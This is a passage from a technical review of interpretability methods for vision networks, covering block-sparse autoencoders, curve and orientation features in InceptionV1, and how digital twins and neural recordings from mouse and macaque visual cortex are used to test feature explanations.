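Fel and colleagues built three versions. The simplest learns the encoder and decoder freely. In the "Grassmannian" version, the directions in a block are perpendicular to each other and the encoder reuses the decoder's weights. The "group lasso" version subtracts a threshold from each block's length instead of keeping a fixed number of blocks. With a threshold of 1, a block at (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to 4, which moves it to (2.4, 3.2) and keeps its angle at 53 degrees. Subtracting 1 from each coordinate would give (2, 3) and change the angle to 56 degrees.

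The length of an active block's contribution indicates how strongly the feature is present, like the activation of an ordinary autoencoder feature. The contribution's position within the block indicates which variant of the feature is present, such as the direction a curve faces. Training produces arbitrary axes within each block, so Fel and colleagues apply principal component analysis to the block's contributions across many images. They then read the position along the resulting axes, starting with the one along which the contributions vary most.

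Fel and colleagues compare a block to the complex cells of V1. Two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter of a cycle in phase respond to stripes of phase φ, at their preferred orientation and spatial frequency, in proportion to cos φ and sin φ. If the two responses are treated as a vector, its length is the same for every φ and its angle gives the phase. A complex cell outputs only the length, while a block also keeps the angle.

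### Recovery of known parts

For their synthetic test, Fel and colleagues built each activation by adding together four of 128 known parts. Half the parts were single directions, and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals. They matched each part to the block that best predicted its presence, then measured how much of the part's variation that block reproduced (R²).

| Method | Average R² |
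|---|---|
| Best possible, with the true active parts given | 0.99 |
| Block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| Standard TopK autoencoder | about 0.53 |

The scoring makes a tiled dictionary look worse than it is. For the standard autoencoder, Fel and colleagues used only as many directions as the part has dimensions, so they would score a circle tiled by ten features on only the best two. An R² of 0.53 shows that a few directions can't represent the whole shape, but not that the full dictionary fails to represent it. The test data also match the new method's assumption exactly, since they are noise-free sums of low-dimensional shapes. The test therefore shows that the featurizer works when its assumption holds, but not whether networks satisfy that assumption.

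### One block for every curve

In InceptionV1, a single Grassmannian block was active for drawn curves at every orientation. It represented them as one connected shape, whereas the ten curve units and Gorton's features each cover only some orientations. Fel and colleagues gave the block 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, to see how many it would use.

As a drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution moves along a closed loop. The researchers split this movement into Fourier modes. Mode 1 goes around once per full turn of the curve, mode 2 twice and mode 3 three times.

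| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the block's variance | 59% | 18% | 12% |
| Share in the network's own curve response | 44% | 26% | 17% |
| Share when noise replaces everything beyond mode 1 | 66% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

Any closed loop can be written as a sum of Fourier modes, so higher modes aren't remarkable by themselves. But noise of matching strength produced almost nothing in modes 2 and 3, and the network's own response contained even more of them than the block did, so the block evidently didn't introduce them.

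The higher modes have a practical use, because they make nearby orientations easier to tell apart. The average similarity between the block's vectors for two curves an angle Δ apart is proportional to

0.59 cos Δ + 0.18 cos 2Δ + 0.12 cos 3Δ

if we ignore the remaining 11% of the variance. This falls to half its peak at about 39 degrees. On a plain circle, with mode 1 alone, it would take 60 degrees.

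The circle explains why single directions fit orientation poorly, but the network's code for orientation uses more than two dimensions. Each mode needs its own plane, so the first three occupy six dimensions, and a block with only two would miss at least 41% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues suggest that curve detectors which respond again after a half-turn read mode 2. This is plausible because mode 2 is the same for a curve and for that curve after a half-turn, but confirming it would require analyzing the weights. No experiment has removed or rotated the block's contribution and measured the effect on InceptionV1's output, so the block describes the curve code but doesn't show how later layers use it.

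The curve block is the method's best result on a low-level feature, and it concerns a property that experts had already mapped. Fel and colleagues didn't report a similar test for the Gabor filters and lines in InceptionV1's first three layers, so it is unknown whether one block would represent both orientation and spatial frequency, or whether the dictionary would split spatial frequency into bands.

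In their other experiments, which concern deeper features, they searched the last layer of DINOv3 for blocks that track the lighting in computer-generated scenes with a moving sun. The length of one block tracked the brightness of the lit object across several objects, and another block tracked the amount of shadow. These results show that learned features can be checked against a measured quantity without captions. They are weaker evidence for blocks in particular, because the block's length tracked brightness, and a single direction can also provide a length.

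### The cost of naming the active parts

Fel and colleagues compared blocks with single directions on real activations by counting the bits needed to transmit an activation. The total includes the bits to identify the active parts, send their coordinates and correct the remaining error, plus a share of the bits for the dictionary, which are spread over all activations.

Blocks save most on naming. Choosing 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes

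log₂ C(1000, 10) ≈ 78 bits

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If each block has three directions, an ordinary autoencoder of the same size has 3,000 directions, of which 30 are active. Choosing these takes

log₂ C(3000, 30) ≈ 239 bits

Both methods then have to send 30 coordinates. The block version saves 161 bits because the three directions in a block always come together.

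A tiling autoencoder could save many of these bits by using one direction per feature. Specifying which 10 of 3,000 directions are active takes about 94 bits, and only 10 coordinates then have to be encoded, but the reconstruction is worse. With this error included in the total, Grassmannian blocks needed fewer bits than single directions on DINOv3 at every dictionary size and sparsity level tested, and blocks of two to four directions did best.

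This comparison allowed a 20% reconstruction error, because it barely reduced performance on classification and segmentation. Depth estimation needed an error of about 10% or less. Nobody measured how much error would be acceptable for reading out stripe angle or fineness. The lost 20% could contain little or most of this information, so the savings don't show that blocks are an efficient description of low-level features.

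### Would a random network give the same features?

Most checks on learned features test whether a person or model can describe them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both trained and with random weights. They found that a good score on such a check doesn't prove that the network learned anything.

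A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and then used the explanation to pick out the words that activate it. In the largest model, explanations of features from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network. When the researchers fed in pure noise instead of word vectors, the scores fell to near chance. In smaller models, explanations for the random networks scored lower than those for the trained ones. The random networks' features were simpler, and many responded to only one or a few words. They didn't become more abstract in deeper layers.

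Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may pass on structure that its input already has. They didn't test vision networks, but their concern is especially relevant to low-level features because photographs contain a lot of such structure. Olshausen and Field obtained oriented filters from photographs without using a network. An autoencoder trained on a random vision network's activations might therefore find clean edge features even though the network has learned nothing.

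However, Mohan and colleagues had earlier found that the early layers of an OpenCLIP model became orientation-selective soon after training began, so random weights alone didn't produce the same selectivity. Their result applies to the network's own neurons, not to directions learned by an autoencoder. The noise test for the curve block doesn't show whether a featurizer would learn similar directions from a random network either, because it passed artificial inputs through a block trained on the real network. The direct control would be to train the same featurizer on InceptionV1 with random weights and repeat the sweep of drawn curves. The hand-built circuit and the weights already make a random origin unlikely for the curve family, so this control matters more for features that nobody has traced.

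### Low scores and broken-up regions

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus et al., September 2026) reported that vision autoencoders can reconstruct activations well and still have features that are hard to explain. The study combined three kinds of autoencoder with three image encoders and three collections of object photographs. A captioning model described each cell of a 4 by 4 grid over the image. A language model turned the captions into an explanation of each feature, then predicted the feature's activation in cells of other images. Each explanation's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

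| Autoencoder | Share of features active at once | Reconstruction R² | Average explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a sparsity penalty | 50% | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one by one | 0.8% | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.35 |

The common measures of autoencoder quality mostly did not agree with each other or with this score. In a survey of 16 people covering two features, the model's scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with the participants' scores (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

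The low scores in the table may partly reflect a lack of sparsity. An autoencoder with half of its features active at once is hardly sparse, and the only truly sparse kind scored best. Chiaburu and colleagues also acknowledge that captions discard visual information and that most of the explanations used generic terms. The captioning prompt asked for texture, shapes and colours but not for angle or spacing. A feature with perfect orientation tuning could score badly because the captions never mention orientation, so these results provide little evidence about low-level features.

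*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a different kind of fragmentation, in which a feature for grass or a staircase often misses patches within the region it should cover, and other features account for those patches. An ordinary autoencoder treats each patch separately, so shuffling the patches of an image wouldn't change its loss, and the loss doesn't favor a single feature that covers the whole lawn.

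Spatial-SAE, an alternative to the ordinary autoencoder, uses one part of its dictionary for content that neighbouring patches share and another for local detail. On DINOv2 activations with the TopK rule, its best feature for each labelled class reached 65.4% of the accuracy score of a directly trained classifier, up from 57.5%. However, its reconstruction was less accurate. Its R² was lower than the ordinary autoencoder's by 0.11 for content that varies slowly across the image and by 0.37 for content that changes quickly from patch to patch.

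These frequencies measure change between patches, not how fine a pattern is. The example unit's stripes are 14 pixels apart in a 224-pixel image, the width of one DINOv2 patch. In a striped shirt, neighbouring patches would contain nearly the same stripes, so a feature for them could vary slowly even though the pattern is fine. Spatial-SAE might describe such a texture more cleanly. A single edge or curve crosses only a thin line of patches, so it belongs to the quickly changing content that the method reconstructs worst. Mencattini and colleagues argue that this content holds little of conceptual interest, which is reasonable for lawns and staircases but not for edge detectors.

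## Checking explanations against recorded neural responses

An experimenter can measure an artificial unit's exact response to any image. Living cells are harder to test because recording time limits an experiment to several thousand images and a cell's response to the same image varies between showings.

The weakest check of an explanation is whether it predicts recorded responses that researchers set aside. A stronger check is to make new stimuli from the explanation and predict the cell's responses to them with a digital twin, as Lad and colleagues did with captions. The strongest is to show the new stimuli to the animal while recording from the same cell.

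Suppose the explanation of a cell is "stripes at 30 degrees", but the cell responds strongly only when there is a corner. Photographs with strong edges at 30 degrees often contain corners too, so the explanation will predict the set-aside responses fairly well. A 30-degree grating has no corners, so the cell's weak response to it would expose the mistake. A twin would expose the mistake only if it had learned from the recordings that the corner matters.

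### How noise limits a prediction score

Even a perfect explanation can't reach a correlation of 1 with the recorded responses, because it can predict only the part of the response that is the same at every showing. If v is the variance of the noise on a single showing divided by the variance of the repeatable part, and the researchers average n showings of each image, the highest possible correlation is

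1 / √(1 + v/n)

For a cell with four times as much noise as signal (v = 4), the limit is 0.45 for single showings, 0.85 for averages of ten and 0.96 for averages of fifty. A perfect model of this cell could therefore score only 0.45 on single showings, the same as a poor model of a reliable cell.

To separate the two cases, researchers show some images repeatedly to estimate each neuron's limit, then divide the score by it. Ding, Tran and colleagues did this for 33,714 neurons from 14 mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), using 100 test images that each mouse saw ten times. Their twins had a median normalised correlation of 0.71. Squaring this gives about 0.50, so for the median neuron the twin explained about half of the variance that a perfect model could.

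Correcting for noise doesn't make the score strict about orientation. Suppose an explanation gives the right tuning width but the wrong angle, and the experimenter tests it on gratings at random angles with no noise at all. For the example unit of the earlier sections, which has a half-width of 20 degrees, an error of 15 degrees still leaves a correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual responses. For the median macaque V1 cell, with a half-width of about 34 degrees, it leaves 0.84. The error has to exceed 31 degrees before the correlation for the median cell drops below 0.4, the level at which several studies accept a twin. (These figures assume von Mises tuning curves.)

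### A learned dictionary that predicts macaque V1

Held-out responses are more useful for comparing two explanations of the same cells, since the noise is the same for both. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021) compared two sets of basic filters for macaque V1 neurons this way in *Complexity and diversity in sparse code priors*. One set consisted of Gabor filters at eight orientations and three scales. The other came from a method related to Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding algorithm, trained on natural photographs without any neural data, and included corners, curves and crosses as well as edges.

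For each neuron, the researchers built a small network, fixed one set of 24 filters as its first layer and trained only the rest. The recordings came from the upper layers of V1 in two macaques, which had viewed up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns made from 138 basic shapes. An earlier study had sorted the neurons into two groups, classing a neuron as complex if no single bar or edge drove it above half its peak response. About 40% were complex. The table gives the average correlation between the networks' predictions and held-out responses.

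| Neurons | Monkey A, Gabor filters | Monkey A, learned filters | Monkey E, Gabor filters | Monkey E, learned filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation-tuned | 0.389 | 0.424 | 0.544 | 0.588 |
| Complex | 0.319 | 0.408 | 0.387 | 0.488 |

The learned filters improved the score by 8 to 9% for the orientation-tuned neurons and by 26 to 28% for the complex ones. All the scores are higher for monkey E, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better recordings, so the filters can be judged only by comparing scores within one animal.

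The Gabor network did poorly on the complex neurons even though it could combine many filters at different positions. A single Gabor function would presumably describe them even worse. The sorting and the scores come from the same recordings, so they aren't independent evidence that these neurons prefer complex patterns. The stimuli also favoured such patterns, because 7,900 of the 9,500 were designed to contain more than a simple orientation.

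In monkey A, the learned filters predicted responses about as well as the best network that learned its own first layer (0.453 versus 0.448), with half as many trained parameters. Halving the training set lowered their score by 3.3%, compared with 8.1% for the network that learned everything from the recordings.

### Why prediction can't settle an explanation

Wu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of 24 filters from a pool of 35, and all the sets predicted V1 responses about equally well, with an average correlation of 0.445 and a standard deviation of 0.008. The recordings therefore support a diverse set of filters, but they don't identify which filters a neuron uses or show that V1 neurons are built from those in the learned dictionary.

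Wu and colleagues also tested their methods on artificial neurons with known filters. The networks that learned their own first layer predicted these neurons well, but in the published example their learned filters looked like noise. The network with the fixed dictionary did better, and the filter it ranked as most important matched the true one. However, it had an advantage because some of the artificial neurons' filters came from the same dictionary.

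The problem also affects digital twins. Lima and colleagues trained their eight types of twin on the same recordings from three freely moving mice, and two of them predicted held-out responses almost equally well. The table gives their scores, including accuracy on the eight-orientation grating test.

| Twin | Correlation with recorded responses | Contrast detection | Orientation readout |
|---|---|---|---|
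| Original design (Xu and colleagues, 2023) | 0.527 | 0.908 | 0.776 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.533 | 0.906 | 0.614 |

The twin with the slightly higher prediction score was much worse at orientation. The gap of 0.16 is larger than the standard deviations across training runs, which were 0.02 and 0.09. A researcher using these twins to study orientation could reach different conclusions depending on which one they picked, and could not detect the problem from the prediction scores.

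Prediction scores are still informative, since across all eight types, twins that predicted responses better also tended to support a better orientation readout (r = 0.79). The readout used the output of the twin's visual encoder, an intermediate stage that feeds a recurrent network, so the SqueezeNet twin may contain the missing orientation information in a form that a linear readout can't use.

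Such differences persist partly because the properties an explanation is about rarely vary independently in natural videos. More natural video of the same kind would mostly leave two twins with equal scores still tied. To choose between them, a researcher can look for images on which their predictions differ and record the responses to those images.

### Directions and features from recorded populations

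The decompositions in the previous section assume that a feature can be a direction across many units. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions in networks and brains. They used K-means to cluster images that produced similar patterns of activity, and treated the centre of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar its five most activating images were to each other according to LPIPS, a network-based measure of visual similarity.

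In an early layer of a ResNet50 classifier, the cluster directions scored higher than single neurons, sparse autoencoder directions, and directions from three other standard methods.

Human judgements support the scoring method more than they support this result. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, people saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that barely did, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues had a program make the same choice by visual similarity. Its choices agreed with people's with an AUC of up to 0.71 in early layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but agreement was weaker in later layers. The human data cover only single neurons, so people had not judged whether the cluster directions were easier to interpret.

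The score could also be misleading for orientation units. The example unit's top images might show a fence, a striped shirt and a staircase, which share an angle but otherwise look different. A perfectly tuned orientation unit could therefore score lower than a unit that responds to green lawns. Untrained networks showed the same advantage for clusters over neurons, so a higher score doesn't prove that training created the direction.

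The single-cell recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late visual area that responds strongly to objects and faces. One dataset had 449 recording sites and the other had 159 neurons. Clusters scored higher than single neurons in both datasets, but these results can't show whether clustering would help in the same way with orientation in V1.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) analyses POYO+, a transformer that decodes what a mouse was seeing or doing from the recorded activity of neurons in its visual cortex. A digital twin, by contrast, predicts neural activity from images. The researchers inserted a sparse autoencoder with 192 features just before POYO+'s final step and tested it with V1 recordings from mice that had viewed gratings drifting in one of eight directions at one of five temporal frequencies.

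Temporal frequency measures how fast the pattern flickers, in light-dark cycles passing a point each second. The eight directions and five frequencies give 40 combinations, or bins. The median autoencoder feature was active in 40% of the bins, compared with 90% for the model's original coordinates. The autoencoder features are therefore considerably more selective, though accuracy at identifying the direction or the frequency fell slightly, from about 45% to just over 40%.

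Some of this selectivity follows from the design, because the autoencoder spreads 64 coordinates over 192 features and keeps at most 20 active at a time. Freeman and colleagues also binned activity by the model's own estimates of direction and frequency rather than by the gratings the mouse saw, so if an estimate was wrong, the activity would count towards the wrong bin. Removing the features associated with a property made the model worse at estimating it, which shows that the model uses them. But each feature summarises the decoder's representation of a whole population of neurons, not the tuning of a particular cell.

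### Orientation and category in brain scans

Functional MRI measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. It can't measure the tuning curve of a single neuron, but it can cover all of a person's visual areas at once.

Klindt and colleagues applied their method to scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. In the one person whose brain areas they analysed in detail, cluster directions were easier to predict than single voxels in every area. In early areas, including part of V1, the advantage tended to be largest when the researchers measured similarity by average colour. In later areas, it was largest when they used object category. This order is expected, but average colour contains no information about orientation or spatial frequency.

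Buildings contain many vertical edges, so a brain region that responds to them may prefer the category, the orientation, or both. A vertical-edge unit can be captioned "buildings" because of the same confound. Comparing images within a category can separate the two preferences. If a region responds only to the category, its response should be about the same for all buildings. If the response still rises with the amount of vertical edge, the region has an orientation preference that the category doesn't explain.

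Henderson, Tarr and Wehbe (2023) examined this confound in *Low-level tuning biases in higher visual cortex reflect the semantic informativeness of visual features*, using the same collection of scans. They showed that Gabor features in photographs are reliably associated with categories such as faces and buildings, and they fitted each voxel's responses with Gabor features at different positions. Regions that prefer a category also tended to prefer the low-level features that go with it, and further analysis showed that the category preference alone didn't produce the low-level preference. A correct category label therefore doesn't rule out that orientation or spatial frequency also drives a region's response.

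### What excites and what suppresses a neuron

For single cells, a twin can extend a check to far more images than an animal could view. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, used twins to study suppression, which explanations based on top-activating images leave out. They analysed 453 V1 and 394 V4 neurons, from two macaques for each area. The monkeys viewed thousands of images for 120 milliseconds each, and saw a smaller test set 20 to 50 times. The researchers kept the 443 V1 and 205 V4 neurons for which the twin's predictions correlated above 0.4 with the average responses to the test set.

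To find each neuron's most and least activating images, they optimized images to raise or lower the twin's predicted response and also ranked 1.2 million photographs by that response. For the least activating images, they concentrated on neurons whose responses weren't sparse. These neurons fired at a noticeable background rate, so their activity could fall below it.

In V1, the exciting images showed familiar features: edges and gratings at particular orientations and spatial frequencies. The suppressive images were also clearly structured. They differed from the exciting ones in orientation, spatial frequency, phase or texture, often in several of these at once, and were not simply edges at right angles to the preferred one.

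Karantzas and colleagues ran the same search on simulated cells to see what the standard models would predict. The least activating images of a simulated simple cell had the preferred orientation but with light and dark shifted, and those of a simulated complex cell had nothing in common. The recorded V1 neurons fitted neither pattern. A complete explanation of such a neuron would therefore need separate descriptions of what excites it and what suppresses it.

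To check the predictions against real neurons, the researchers took the test images with the highest and lowest predicted responses for each neuron and looked up where they ranked among its recorded responses. In non-sparse neurons, the image predicted highest ranked near the top, and the image predicted lowest produced a response below the background rate. In sparse neurons, the image predicted highest also ranked near the top, but the image predicted lowest could rank almost anywhere, as one would expect if most images leave these neurons near a low background rate.

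This supports the claim that suppression is real and predictable, but it tests only moderately extreme images. The best of the 75 images in the V1 test set represents the top 1.3% of photographs, while the 15 best of 1.2 million photographs are about 1,000 times rarer. The researchers also used the test set to select the neurons that the twins predict well, which makes some success on the same images likely. This selection can hardly matter in V1, where 98% of neurons passed, but it could inflate the V4 results, where only 52% did.

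Karantzas and colleagues also checked the extreme images with separately trained twins, which likewise predicted that the images would strongly excite or suppress the neurons. For V4, the second twin had a completely different architecture, so the predictions are unlikely to depend on a quirk of one network. But the second twins were trained on the same recordings, so they could share any mistake that the recordings don't correct.

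### A perceptual space that fits V1 poorly

Karantzas and colleagues next asked whether a neuron's response to any image depends on how much the image resembles the neuron's most and least activating images. They measured resemblance with DreamSim, a network adjusted to match human judgements of how similar two images look. For each of about 200,000 computer-rendered images, they computed its similarity to the neuron's most activating image and to the least activating one. They then used linear regression to predict the neuron's response from these two similarities.

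On average, the regression explained 23% of the variation in the responses of non-sparse V4 neurons and 13% for sparse ones. When random images replaced the two extremes, these figures fell to 4% and 2%. The extremes therefore matter, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. Noise can't account for the unexplained part, because the regression predicted the twin's responses, which are the same each time an image is shown.

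The regression explained less in V1 than in V4, even though the V1 twins were more accurate. Karantzas and colleagues think this is probably because DreamSim doesn't represent low-level features the way V1 neurons do. A zebra and a striped shirt look very different to a person, but a V1 neuron may respond to both in the same way if the stripes match. The neuron may also respond to only one of two similar-looking photographs of the same zebra if the zebra has turned slightly between them.

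Any check that compares images or captions by overall similarity may ignore orientation. A low score in V1 could therefore come from the similarity measure or from a poor explanation. Measuring similarity in a space whose coordinates are orientation, spatial frequency and position would be a fairer test for V1.

### The reviewers' objections

In the published eLife reviews of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, one reviewer called the study comprehensive and convincing. The other thought the twin predicted enough V4 neurons poorly to cast doubt on the V4 results. The authors replied that V4 neurons have more complex tuning and that the twins lack some context, such as the edges of the image and the images shown just before. They added that restricting the analysis to well-predicted neurons protects the conclusions. It does for those neurons,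 but the other half of V4 could behave differently.

The critical reviewer also pointed out that equalising overall contrast removes its effect only if neurons respond linearly. The authors accepted this and now say contrast may still influence the results, especially for suppression. This matters for V1 because an image could be among the least activating partly because its contrast lies in the wrong part of the receptive field. The reviewer also asked whether DreamSim, a measure based on human judgements, suits macaques. The authors cited evidence that people and macaques judge similarity alike, and said they were developing a measure based on macaque recordings.

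The reviewer also doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" is much of a conceptual advance, since earlier studies had already found that particular images suppress particular neurons. The authors replied that their results went further, showing that neurons share a set of features, so that what excites one often suppresses another. They had some evidence for this across animals, since images that were extreme for neurons in one monkey also tended to be extreme for neurons in the other.

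The most relevant objection here was that nobody had recorded responses to the much larger set of images behind the main findings. The reviewer suggested that the suppression might be visible in the recorded responses to thousands of photographs, which could be analyzed without the twin. The authors explained the advantages of twins and revised the paper without adding new analyses, but the reviewer still considered the points adequately addressed.

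### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

Ding and colleagues recorded from mouse V1 while the mice viewed 5,100 photographs. Overnight, they trained a digital twin and used it to make new images for each neuron. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded from the same neurons.

The researchers wanted to know which changes to an image a neuron tolerates. For each neuron, a program first found the image with the highest predicted response. It then made 20 variants that each kept at least 85% of that predicted response but differed from one another as much as possible in their pixels. *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint of the study, explains that the 85% threshold came from the standard model of complex cells, which respond at least that strongly to their preferred stripes at every phase.

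The 20 variants were practically the same Gabor patch for simulated simple cells, and Gabor patches with different phases for simulated complex cells. Some mouse neurons resembled one or the other, but many had variants that neither model produces. In these, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern in every variant, while the other part contained what looked like different crops of a single texture.

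This suggested that such a neuron responds only when one region contains a fixed pattern and the other contains any part of a particular texture. The researchers built new images that fit this explanation, and others that fit a simpler rival explanation in which the neuron responds to texture crops across its whole receptive field. The table shows the average responses recorded in the mice, relative to the response to the original variants.

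| Images shown to the mice | Response |
|---|---|
| Original variants | 100% |
| Fixed pattern in one part, texture crops in the other | 86% |
| Texture crops across the whole receptive field | 31% |
| Best image with random changes | 55% |
| Photographs similar to the best image | 63% |

The two-part recipe kept most of the response, while the rival lost most of it. The images in the last two rows were closer to the best image in their pixels than the variants were, so being close to the best image is not enough to keep the response. The variants produced 75% of the response to the best image, slightly less than the 85% the twin predicted.

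When the researchers removed the fixed pattern, the response fell to 74% of its usual level. It fell to 33% when they removed the texture, and to 55% when they replaced the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs. They made these changes to slightly different images, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a wrong pattern in the fixed part lowers the response more than no pattern does. This would fit with particular features suppressing the response.

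Most of the tests in living mice used neurons whose variants differed a lot, which are the most likely to have two parts. Ding and colleagues repeated the tests on neurons drawn at random from the roughly 79% of recorded neurons that the twin predicted reliably, and report that the findings held. In a separate test, a classifier used the activity of the surrounding V1 neurons to distinguish two variants with a median accuracy of 80% (chance is 50%), so the differences between variants are not too fine for a mouse to see.

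Top-activating photographs would have been a poor way to find this pattern. When Ding and colleagues searched 41 million crops of photographs, only 37% of neurons had more than 20 crops with a predicted response as high as the variants'. The crops also varied less than the synthesised images, which makes it harder to see which part of the image can change while the response stays high.

### Comparison with high-low frequency detectors

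In 77% of the neurons, the texture had a higher spatial frequency than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues compare this to the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which respond to a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. They suggest that both could help find object boundaries.

To test this, they used photographs of birds with known outlines and filled the bird and the background with gratings of various orientations and spatial frequencies. For 99% of the neurons, the image with the highest predicted response contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in spatial frequency for 39% of neurons, only in orientation for 22% and in both for 38%. Simulated simple and complex cells mostly preferred a single grating, so the abundance of boundaries in the images doesn't explain the result.

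But the mice never saw these images, so the responses to them are only the twin's predictions. The recordings therefore confirm the two parts of the receptive field, while the preference for changes in spatial frequency is supported mainly by predictions. Some of the predicted effects are also small. With natural images, the median correlation between a neuron's predicted response and spatial frequency was 0.09 in the texture region and −0.14 in the fixed region.

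The resemblance to InceptionV1 also has limits. A high-low detector in the network mainly compares amounts of fine and coarse texture, so it should respond to many patterns on both sides, as long as one side is fine and the other coarse. The mouse neurons respond to different crops of the texture on one side but need a specific pattern on the other. In addition, 22% of them preferred a boundary where only the orientation changes, which a detector that only compares fineness would not pick up.

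High-low detectors are also a small family, making up 15 of the 256 units in their layer, while most of the mouse neurons tested preferred images with a finer texture in one part. "Prefers fine texture next to a coarser pattern" could reasonably describe both. To test whether the similarity goes further, researchers could run Ding and colleagues' procedure on the InceptionV1 detectors and see whether their variants also keep one side fixed. They could also show the mice gratings that differ only in spatial frequency across a boundary, then swap the two sides. A neuron that works like the network's detectors should respond strongly to one arrangement and hardly at all to the other.
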